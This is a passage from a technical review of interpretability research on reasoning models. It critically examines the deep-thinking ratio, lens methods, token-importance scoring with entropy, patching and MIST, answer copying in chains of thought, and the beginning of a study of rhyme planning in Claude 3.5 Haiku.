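The idea that late settling means more work comes from early-exit models, which use fewer layers for easy predictions. Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. To test whether it reflects difficulty, they compared the prediction depth of Pythia-12B's answers to 11 sets of multiple-choice questions with how late in training each answer settled. Answers that settled later in training also tended to settle in later layers of the finished model, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across the tasks.

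### The deep-thinking ratio

*Think Deep, Not Just Long*, by researchers at Google and the University of Virginia, applies this idea to every token of a response:

1. Apply the logit lens after each layer to get a series of next-token distributions.
2. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each of them and the final distribution.
3. At each layer, keep the smallest divergence so far (the running minimum).
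4. Find the first layer at which the running minimum is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
5. Count the token as a "deep-thinking token" if its settling depth is at least 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up.

In a 36-layer model, a deep-thinking token is one whose prediction settles at layer 31 or later, since 0.85 × 36 = 30.6. A response's deep-thinking ratio is the share of its tokens that meet this threshold. The distributions in this calculation all predict the same token, which makes them easier to compare than predictions at adjacent positions.

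The threshold is fairly loose. If the final layer gives a token a probability of 100%, a middle layer counts as settled once it gives that token about 30%, or about 12% if the divergence is measured in nats instead of bits.

The running minimum does not enforce a strict notion of settling, although the paper introduces it for that purpose. It first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. If the divergence falls to 0.45 at layer 12, rises to 0.8 at layer 20, and falls again to 0.2 at layer 33, the token counts as settled at layer 12, even though the prediction changes a lot in later layers.

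Settling depth also depends on how certain the final prediction is. Suppose a middle layer gives 16 tokens equal probability. If the final layer puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is 0.83 bits and the prediction counts as unsettled at the middle layer. If the final layer instead gives equal probability to eight of them, the divergence is 0.31 bits and the prediction counts as settled. A response with many confident predictions may therefore get a higher ratio for that reason alone.

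### How well the ratio predicts accuracy

The experiment covered eight model settings: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each setting produced 25 responses per question on the maths competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sorted the responses into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio, calculated each bin's accuracy, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

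The paper's headline correlation of 0.828 is for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, averaged over the four benchmarks. The average across all eight settings is 0.687. The table compares that average with those of three other measures over the same settings. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform, and negative entropy is higher when the model is more certain.

| Benchmark | Deep-thinking ratio | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Shorter response |
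|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.571 | 0.594 |

The ratio had the highest average correlation, but it beat self-certainty in only 20 of the 32 combinations of setting and benchmark. Two of its correlations were negative, both on AIME 2024 (−0.19 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking). Each correlation is over only five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and only 12 of the 32 do. Binning also hides the variation between individual responses, so even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't mean that the ratio predicts whether a particular response is right.

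Replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed GPT-OSS-120B's correlation on AIME 2025 from 0.87 to −0.70. The paper attributes this to KL divergence being unstable when the early layers' predictions are nearly flat. That may be right, but if late settling were a robust sign of effort, measuring the same change differently shouldn't reverse the result.

The simple interpretation also fits poorly with results from GPT-OSS-120B, which was more accurate at higher reasoning effort but had a lower deep-thinking ratio. The paper suggests that at higher effort the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each one needs less revision. It also warns that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes.

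For one AIME geometry problem, a correct response had a higher share of late-settling ("deep-thinking") tokens than an incorrect one, but far fewer of them in total. The correct response had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% were late-settling. The incorrect response had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were late-settling. That is about 3,850 late-settling tokens, more than five times as many as in the correct response, yet the incorrect response ended in a guess.

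### Choosing responses early

The paper also uses the ratio to save computation when a model answers the same question many times. The usual method samples 48 responses and takes the most common answer. Its method, Think@n, starts 48 responses, calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, finishes only the 24 with the highest ratios, and takes a vote among those. This cut generated tokens by 48 to 50%.

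| Model | Benchmark | Vote among all 48 | Best 24 by self-certainty | Best 24 by deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| | AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| | AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
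| | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight comparisons. It saves compute by abandoning half the responses after 50 tokens, so selecting by self-certainty saved about as much, and selecting at random would too. The paper's table doesn't include a randomly selected half, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the ratio and how much from the vote. The gains are also small. Two percentage points on AIME is less than one problem, and the paper reports GPT-OSS-120B's full vote on AIME 2025 as 92.7% in one place and 90.0% in another.

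The first 50 tokens were enough for the selection. GPT-OSS-120B's responses to AIME 2025 averaged about 6,400 tokens, so this was less than 1% of the text. Accuracy on that benchmark was 94.7% with 50 tokens, 92.0 to 92.7% with prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with the full text. The first 50 tokens of a competition solution mostly restate the problem or set up notation. If their ratio predicts success, it probably reflects how the model approaches the problem, or how easy the problem is for it, rather than a decisive calculation at one of those tokens.

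### Which tokens settle late

In a heatmap of GPT-OSS-120B's answer to a GPQA question, predictions of function words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly early layers, as did predictions of formulaic parts of the answer. Predictions of tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late, as did those of the answers "13" and "(D)". After its first appearance, "13" settled progressively earlier, as would be expected if the model computed the number once and then copied it.

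This is an advantage over entropy, which is often low at the result of a successful calculation. The layers predict "13" at the position of the preceding "=", so a researcher studying the calculation should examine the vectors there rather than at "13" itself.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary text with the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, articles and other determiners first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In names and other facts that take several tokens, such as "New York", the first token took the most layers to become the top prediction. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens did so at layers 27, 20 and 12 on average.

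However, a function word that settles early may not have been easy to predict. In Pythia-6.9B's first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% in the last layer. These early predictions are mostly default guesses, and later layers replaced about 80% of them. When the right token is "the", the default guess is correct before the model has used much of the context, so the token counts as settled early even if later layers did a lot of computation to confirm it.

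Token type could therefore explain much of the link between the ratio and accuracy. The incorrect geometry solution is full of phrases like "Wait" and "maybe easier", while the correct one has long stretches of equations. If predictions settle late for results that follow operators and early for ordinary prose, the equations alone would raise the correct solution's ratio.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, documented an error of this kind in a different experiment. They slightly disturbed the early or late layers of three models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the token three positions ahead in GSM8K solutions and Wikipedia text. Overall, the early layers seemed to matter more for maths, by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. But GSM8K solutions contain about three times as many whitespace tokens, and disturbing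 the late layers made the models predict a space at most positions, which was often correct in the maths text. When they excluded whitespace tokens, the difference reversed to between −1.3 and −3.3 points. A similar check on the deep-thinking ratio would compare correct and incorrect responses separately for each type of token, such as numbers, operators and connectives.

Measures of late-layer activity also do not all favour the same tokens. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) tracked internal features associated with reasoning in Qwen3 models. These features were most active on content tokens at layer 20 and on structural tokens at layer 30. The prediction of a connective can therefore settle early under the lens while features associated with reasoning are still active on it in the late layers.

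Late settling may also be too common to narrow a search. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a token settles at the first layer where the logit lens's top prediction matches that of every later layer. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 85% in GPT-OSS-20B and 33% in the base Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's lower share may partly reflect repetitive text, since one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different tokens. Hu's definition also counts a switch between "big" and "large" in the final layers as late settling, even if the two had been almost equally likely for many layers.

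### Whether the lens finds the right layer

All these settling depths depend on what a lens shows. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the logit lens assumes a middle layer stores a concept in the direction it will have at the output. Only the last layers have to use those directions, because the model turns only the final vector into a prediction. A middle layer could already contain the answer in a different form, and the lens would show it only after a later layer converted it.

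The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the current input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The lens also favours some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average predictions of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B is 0.0068 bits. Unlike a uniform delay across tokens, this bias changes the ranking of tokens by settling depth, because it makes the favoured tokens appear to settle early and others late.

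*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied the logit lens to a language model adapted to process images. Until about layer 45, the lens scored "dog" above "cat" on parts of a picture that showed a cat. Another lens could distinguish the two animals from the first layer. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model recognises the cat very late.

Text models show the same problem on a smaller scale. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examined a model completing the line that begins "It was the best of times". The logit lens showed the computation leading from "best" to "worst" only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it beginning six layers earlier. The tuned lens also suggested that the middle layers determine that an opposite superlative should come next, and the last layers turn this into the word "worst".

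The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. In the test of prediction depth on Pythia-12B, the tuned lens gave correlations of 0.41 and 0.59 on two of the tasks, QNLI and QQP, while the logit lens gave −0.10 and −0.34. The deep-thinking ratio uses the logit lens, so repeating its main experiment with a tuned lens would show how much its results depend on that choice.

There is some causal evidence that the tuned lens relies mostly on information the model also uses. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens, then erased them from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens correlated at 0.89 with its influence on the model's own output.

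But the tuned lens may also place a decision too early. Its training rewards any match with the final output, including one based on a correlation the model doesn't use. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that, on problems with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens instead, which estimates how a small change to a middle vector would affect the final vectors at the same position and later ones, averaged over ordinary text. This is the lens that detected the cat from the first layer.

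### What the late layers do

Even a perfect lens would only show when the next-token prediction changes, and the last changes may concern wording more than content. In the "best of times" example, the model represents the idea of an opposite before it settles on the word. Hu also found that the lens's entropy falls in the middle layers, before the top prediction becomes final, so the late layers often select among a few remaining candidates.

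In some tasks, that choice is the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, the valid options became the top predictions in the first half of the model's layers, and the leading option often kept changing in the second half. They confirmed the boundary between these two stages with activation patching, which doesn't require a lens. They took a vector from a run on a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and put it into the same layer of a run on a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer. The model therefore fixed the set of possible answers between those layers.

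Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama-3.1-70B at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measured how much the computation in later layers changed. Layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the same position. But when they skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured only the positions after it, skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect, except for a few at the very top. They conclude that the late layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't compute intermediate results for later use.

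*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different intervention, removing internal features that respond to a single token. Removing them in late layers changed that token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in early layers. Removal in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption further along in the model as removal in late layers. Some of the difference in disruption is unavoidable, because early layers have more layers after them.

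These results weaken the case for using settling depth to find the computation that later tokens rely on. If most of that computation happens in the first half of the layers, a late change in the prediction is a poor indicator of it. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that information the model relies on later may never appear among the top-ranked tokens, so the lens may miss work meant for a later token, such as a plan for the end of a sentence.

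The layer-skipping test leaves out one important way that late layers can affect later positions. Csordás and colleagues kept the text the same in both runs, so a skipped layer could affect later positions only through the internal vectors. When a model writes its own text, the late layers also determine which token it writes, and every later position can attend to that token. If the late layers at "=" change the prediction from 12 to 13, the rest of the solution will use 13. Late layers can therefore determine the answer even if no later position uses their vectors directly.

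Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers, comparing MATH problems of different difficulty and questions that required combining different numbers of facts. In neither case did the depth of the layers that influenced later predictions increase with difficulty. This doesn't necessarily contradict the link between prediction depth and difficulty in Pythia-12B, because the two experiments measure different things. A harder question could make the model settle on one option at a later layer without making it carry out a longer chain of steps.

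No published experiment seems to have skipped the late layers at the tokens that the deep-thinking ratio marks and checked whether the final answer changes. No other group seems to have replicated the ratio's correlation with accuracy, either. Skipping layers only at those tokens would be misleading, because a late-settling token's prediction before the last layers differs from the final one by definition. Skipping those layers will therefore often change the token, and changing more tokens will usually do more damage. A fair comparison would also replace early-settling tokens of the same type with alternatives that are equally improbable under the model, and then count how often each kind of replacement changes the answer.

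## Tokens the final answer relies on

An answer can depend on a token that was easy to predict and settled in the first few layers, such as a number copied from the question. To find the tokens an answer depends on, researchers remove or restore parts of a finished chain of thought and check whether the model still reaches the same answer.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A token is necessary if removing its content or its internal vectors makes the answer worse, and sufficient if supplying it alone restores the answer. Suppose a model calculates a total from a price and a quantity that each appear once in its reasoning. Both are necessary, but neither is sufficient. If the reasoning instead states the total twice, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

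This redundancy makes removal tests hard to interpret. If five tokens hold the same fact, removing any one of them has no effect, and the same is true of five irrelevant tokens. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to remove all five together or supply one alone.

Activation patching can test both properties. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test sufficiency, a researcher copies some of the model's internal vectors from a run on the Colosseum prompt into a run on the Louvre prompt. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those vectors were enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. To test necessity, the researcher copies vectors from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the model stops answering Rome. Both tests find only what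 differs between the two prompts, so this pair can't show where the model represents the fact that the text is in English.

A vector may also be sufficient because of computation done elsewhere. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. The head, the neuron and both words are necessary, but only the neuron's output is sufficient, because it was computed from intact versions of everything before it. Similarly, the vector at a late token in a chain of thought could restore an answer that the model computed much earlier.

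The model's components can be redundant too. When researchers disable an attention head, another head sometimes takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with removal and checking the result on new examples.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to whole reasoning steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. For necessity, they left the earlier steps intact. For sufficiency, they also changed the numbers in the earlier steps, so the tested step had to supply the right values by itself. The two effects often differed for the same step. On MATH problems, the average of the two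 was at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, for nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B and about a third of those in Kimi-K2.6.

Some of the steps labeled decorative may only have been tested too early. If the model has to answer right after the first step of a long solution, it may get the answer wrong whether or not that step is intact, even if it needs the step later. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) adds that if a model has several routes to the answer, its steps would look decorative in a removal test even if it used all of those routes. Still, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps.

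### The case for removing predictable steps

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, argue that entropy can identify steps the answer doesn't need. They split a chain of thought at blank lines, add up the entropies of the tokens in each step, and replace the steps with the lowest totals with a skip marker. The model then answers from the remaining text. Their argument applies a version of the entropy limit on forks to a whole step S, with A for the answer and R for the rest of the chain:

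I(S; A | R) ≤ H(S | earlier steps).

A step with almost no entropy therefore carries almost no information about the answer beyond what the other steps contain.

The inequality is correct, but mutual information ignores the computation needed to use the information. After "17 × 24 =", the digits 408 add no information, because the question already determines them. A model that has to answer immediately may still need them written out, especially if the product is part of a longer calculation. So the bound shows that the missing step is recoverable in principle, but not that the model can recover it.

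The method worked fairly well. On 50 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its accuracy until more than 80% of its steps had been removed, lowest entropy first. Removing high-entropy steps lowered accuracy immediately, and removing random steps began to lower it at 40%. In a test on 40,000 problems, removing the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy only from 63.7% to 62.2%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of about two problems.

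Removing low-entropy steps may work only about as well as removing random steps when measured by the amount of text removed. Short steps tend to have low total entropy because they have few tokens. On MATH-500 and AIME, the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only 27 to 45% of the tokens, while a random 80% of steps would contain about 80%. Random removal started to hurt at 40% of the steps, or roughly 40% of the text, and Li and colleagues put the safe limit for low-entropy steps at about 40% of the text as well.

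### Entropy against random selection

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* made this comparison with equal numbers of tokens. It tested two models from each of the GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on four sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The researchers ranked the sentences in each chain of thought by average token entropy, kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked sentences up to a token budget, and had the model answer immediately. They compared the results with those from randomly chosen sentences.

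Neither entropy rule consistently beat random selection. The researchers divided accuracy by the accuracy with the full text and averaged the result over all budgets. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the two rules scored between 0.14 below random selection and 0.03 above it. When the budget was at most 30% of the text, keeping low-entropy sentences raised the Qwen3 models' scores on some tasks by up to 0.07, but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2026 by 0.36.

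The different token budgets probably explain much of the conflict with Li and colleagues, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues summed entropies instead of averaging them, tested mostly DeepSeek-distilled models, and replaced each removed step with a marker, which they found more robust than deleting the step outright.

Qwen3-14B kept on average 78% of its full accuracy on AIME 2025 even when given only randomly selected sentences, at budgets of 1 to 30% of the text. Either the reasoning was highly redundant or the selected sentences often contained the answer.

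### Why low-entropy tokens seem useful in maths

Entropy at first looked more useful for individual tokens. On AIME, keeping low-entropy tokens beat random selection by a wide margin in the Qwen3 and smaller Gemma models, though not in either GPT-OSS model. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for removing predictable steps. But Li and colleagues also found that removing individual low-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much sooner than removing whole low-entropy steps.

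In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, the advantage of low-entropy tokens came from numbers, which usually have low entropy in mathematical reasoning. The researchers tested this by keeping only the numbers and, separately, only the low-entropy tokens that weren't numbers. Both did badly at first because the resulting text was almost unreadable. In one example, the kept numbers included the correct answer, 27, several times, but the model answered 729.

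The researchers then used activation patching to give the kept tokens the vectors they had in the full text. The table gives the average share of tokens the six models needed to reach 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Tokens kept first | Without patching | With patching |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Full text | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, excluding numbers | Full text | 70% |
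| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

Low-entropy tokens did better than random ones only because they included many of the numbers, and without those they did much worse.

Numbers were a poor choice outside mathematics. On the logic puzzles, they did worse than random tokens in all six models. On the science questions, the choice of tokens mattered much less, and even patched newlines scored only 0.05 to 0.30 lower than random tokens. The models could probably answer many of these questions without the reasoning, so this benchmark is weak evidence about which tokens they rely on.

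### What "distributed" can mean

The paper concludes that the information needed for the answer is distributed across the whole chain of thought rather than concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule can find. This can be consistent with its result for numbers, which are easy to identify and make up only 9% of the tokens, because each patched vector also carries information that attention brought in from earlier positions. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a number's vector may be sufficient because it contains the results of computation at many other tokens.

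In theory, every vector contains the entire preceding text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost never give a transformer the same final vector at their last token. Because the vectors depend smoothly on the model's weights, two texts can share a vector only for a set of weights so small that random initialisation has zero probability of landing in it. Ordinary training doesn't move the model into that set either. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two texts with the same vector.

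Patching newlines recovered essentially none of the accuracy on AIME 2025. If the presence of information were enough, patching a single newline near the end of the text would have restored the answer. The proof guarantees only that the vectors differ, and the difference may be too small or in the wrong form for later layers to use. So the experiment tests which information the model can use, a narrower question than where information is present.

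The comparison with newlines isn't quite fair, however, because a chain of thought often has too few newlines to fill the budget. Patching an equally small number of digits would show whether newlines fail because of what they contain or because there are so few of them.

"Distributed" could mean that many tokens hold copies of the same information or that each holds a different piece. The models reached 90% of their full accuracy with a random 32% of the tokens, which favours copies. Suppose the answer depends on five tokens. If any one of them is enough, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%. If all five are needed, the chance is 0.32⁵, or about 0.3%. So the models can't have needed many specific tokens at once. The copies don't have to be visible in the text, because patched vectors can also carry them.

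### Copying the answer

The most obvious copies are statements of the answer itself. A model often states its answer in the reasoning and repeats it before finishing. If a shortened chain of thought still contains any of these statements, the model can copy the answer without using the rest of the reasoning.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Changing the numbers and operators in the last third of a solution reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line that stated the answer, the same kind of change reduced accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the late steps had come from that line.

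Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always failed to give the correct answer. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so about 1% of the time. Larger models may be much less likely to copy a stated answer that contradicts the reasoning, but they could still copy a correct one.

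Papamichalis and Ruane found the same problem in tests of shortened reasoning. After a model wrote a chain of thought, they deleted the final boxed answer, kept a fixed share of the remaining tokens, and had the model answer from those. They compared ordinary surprisal with a version that measures surprisal only among content tokens and never keeps connective or formatting tokens.

The content version was more accurate in all five tests, by 2 to 33 percentage points. With ordinary surprisal, 25 to 34% of the budget had gone to connectives and formatting. Excluding those tokens explains only part of the improvement. In the test with the largest gain, excluding them but keeping the old scores added about 6 points, changing the scores but allowing every token added about 5, and making both changes added 33.

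The researchers then deleted the last sentence of the reasoning and every restatement of the correct answer, and repeated the tests. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the model kept half of the tokens.

| Tokens kept | R1-Distill-1.5B | Same, answers removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Same, answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% | 25.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% | 39.7% | 14.8% |
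| Random tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% | 17.8% | 12.2% |
| Random continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 24.2% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| All tokens | 75.5% | 41.2% | 68.8% | 49.5% |

Even with the full reasoning, removing the restated answers reduced accuracy by between a quarter and a half. This drop is only a rough estimate of copying, because the filter also deleted some useful final calculations and missed answers the model had reworded.

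After the deletion, no method of scoring individual tokens beat a random continuous block in any of the five tests, probably because a block is still readable, whereas scattered tokens lose their grammar and the links between numbers. Tests that delete individual tokens therefore partly measure how well the model handles broken text. A fair test of a token score would check whether the tokens it selects beat readable text of the same length.

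With the restated answers left in, the last half of the reasoning did almost as well as the full text in both models. Removing those answers eliminated the last half's advantage over a random block in the distilled model. Much of the advantage remained in the instruction-tuned model, so its late text probably contained useful intermediate results as well as the answer.

Copying could also explain why patched numbers work so well. The selected numbers include restatements of the answer, and their vectors can indicate which number is the answer, while the bare digits in the unpatched text don't. To test this, the researchers would have to delete the restatements and then compute new vectors from the remaining text. If they only deleted the restatements from the shortened text, the other saved vectors would still come from a run that included them.

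### Scoring necessity and sufficiency separately

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, propose a method called MIST that gives each token a score for both properties. Write x for the question, c for the chain of thought, a for the correct answer and hᵢ for the residual-stream vector at token i. The necessity score is the drop in the answer's log-probability when the vector is set to zero:

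φᵢ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c with hᵢ = 0).

For sufficiency, the model sees only the question, and hᵢ replaces the vector at its final position:

ψᵢ = log p(a | x, with hᵢ patched in) − log p(a | x).

Calculating these scores exactly takes a separate run for every token, so MIST approximates them. For a small change to a vector, the change in log p(a) is roughly the gradient times the change in the vector. Setting hᵢ to zero changes it by −hᵢ, so if gᵢ is the gradient at token i,

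φᵢ ≈ gᵢ · hᵢ.

Patching changes the final position's vector from h_f to hᵢ, so

ψᵢ ≈ g_f · (hᵢ − h_f),

where g_f is the gradient at that position in the run without a chain of thought. One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens and layers, so scoring a whole chain takes two backward passes however long it is. MIST then takes a weighted average over the layers and combines the two scores. This is far cheaper than patching every token, but it requires access to the model's weights and the correct answer.

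On 100 MATH solutions, the rankings of tokens by necessity and by sufficiency had a correlation of −0.07 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The top 30% of tokens in the two rankings overlapped by 28%, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Redundancy could be part of the reason, since repeated facts are sufficient but not necessary. Facts that the model has to combine are necessary but not sufficient. The two tests also use a vector very differently, since the sufficiency test moves it to a position that would normally hold a different vector.

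The researchers tested the combined score by deleting low-scoring tokens from correct solutions and training models on the shortened text. They also trained models on solutions with the least surprising tokens deleted, using ordinary surprisal, and call this the perplexity baseline. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to training on full solutions.

| Benchmark | Model | MIST | Surprisal |
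|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4% | −29.2% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | −1.3% | −39.5% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3% | −14.1% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2% | −14.1% |

Surprisal did much worse in every case. With Mistral, it shortened the model's answers more (by 26% instead of 13%), which may partly explain its worse result, but in the other three cases the reductions were similar. When each method kept half of the tokens in GSM8K solutions, MIST kept 75% of the numbers and surprisal kept 33%. Surprisal instead favoured words such as "therefore" and "so".

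This is good evidence against using surprisal to choose training text, but less direct evidence about what the original model relied on, because a model trained on the shortened solutions can learn a new way of writing them. In one GSM8K example, the necessity score was also high for the final answer, so MIST may be rewarding answer copying too.

The approximation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. Suppose there are two copies of a fact, and the answer is right if at least one is present. Let a be 1 if the first copy is present and 0 if it is missing, and define b the same way for the second. The answer's correctness is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which has slope 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. When both copies are present, both slopes are zero, so each copy gets a necessity score of zero, although removing both would make the answer wrong.

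One remedy is to recalculate the scores after each deletion. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) repeatedly delete the token whose removal least reduces the probability of the answer and the remaining reasoning. If a fact appears twice, one copy can be deleted early, but the other then becomes important and is kept. They found that scores calculated from the full text predicted later deletions worse than updated scores did. A token's importance therefore depends on which other tokens remain, so no fixed ranking can fully capture it.

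On GSM8K, this procedure kept equations and mathematical symbols the longest and deleted pronouns and other references early. Models trained on the shortened text were more accurate than models trained on text shortened by surprisal. The procedure is slow because every deletion requires testing all the remaining tokens, but a small network could predict the effect of deleting a token from the attention it received at each head. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the measured probabilities on 1,000 new GSM8K examples. Keeping the tokens that received the most attention is much less reliable. When Papamichalis and Ruane tested this rule on the distilled model, keeping half of the tokens, accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 38.7% for random tokens. They ran this test before removing the restated answers.

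## Planning and storage at predictable tokens

A model's answer can also depend on computation at a token whose text is unrelated to the answer, such as a comma or a line break. For example, the model might select a word at a line break and write it twenty tokens later.

### How a plan escapes the measures

Suppose a model has just finished the first line of a couplet, and only two second lines are possible, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both begin with the same three words, so the model gives each of those words a probability of 100%. After "was", it gives "like" a probability of 60% and "a" a probability of 40%, and every later word again has a probability of 100%. The entropy is 0.97 bits at "was" and zero everywhere else, including at the line break and just before the rhyme.

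If the model worked out "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, neither the entropy there nor the other measures show it. A line break is easy to predict at the end of a line of verse, so its surprisal is low. The logit lens shows when the prediction settles on "His", which doesn't indicate either rhyme word. Comparing the model with another version that also starts the line with "His" shows no shift. The shift between adjacent positions is large because the model goes from predicting a line break to predicting "His", but it would be just as large in a model without a plan.

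The same text always gives the same internal vectors, so the first line fully determines what the model computes at the line break, and this kind of plan isn't a fork. The only random choice is between "like" and "a". Resampling and an entropy search would both find that choice, but they would miss the position where the model computed the two rhymes that made those words the candidates. If the model had computed only one rhyme, no token in the line would be uncertain.

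### The rhyme study

Anthropic researchers found such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with the line about the starving rabbit. They had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end. To find out, they built an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the computation that produced it:

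1. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the small network in each layer computes. It does this with 30 million features, of which few are active at once. Many respond to a single recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit".
2. They substituted these features for the original small networks. They added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and kept the attention patterns from the original run.
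3. Starting from the output "rabbit", they calculated how much each feature at each position had contributed to it, and removed the minor contributions.

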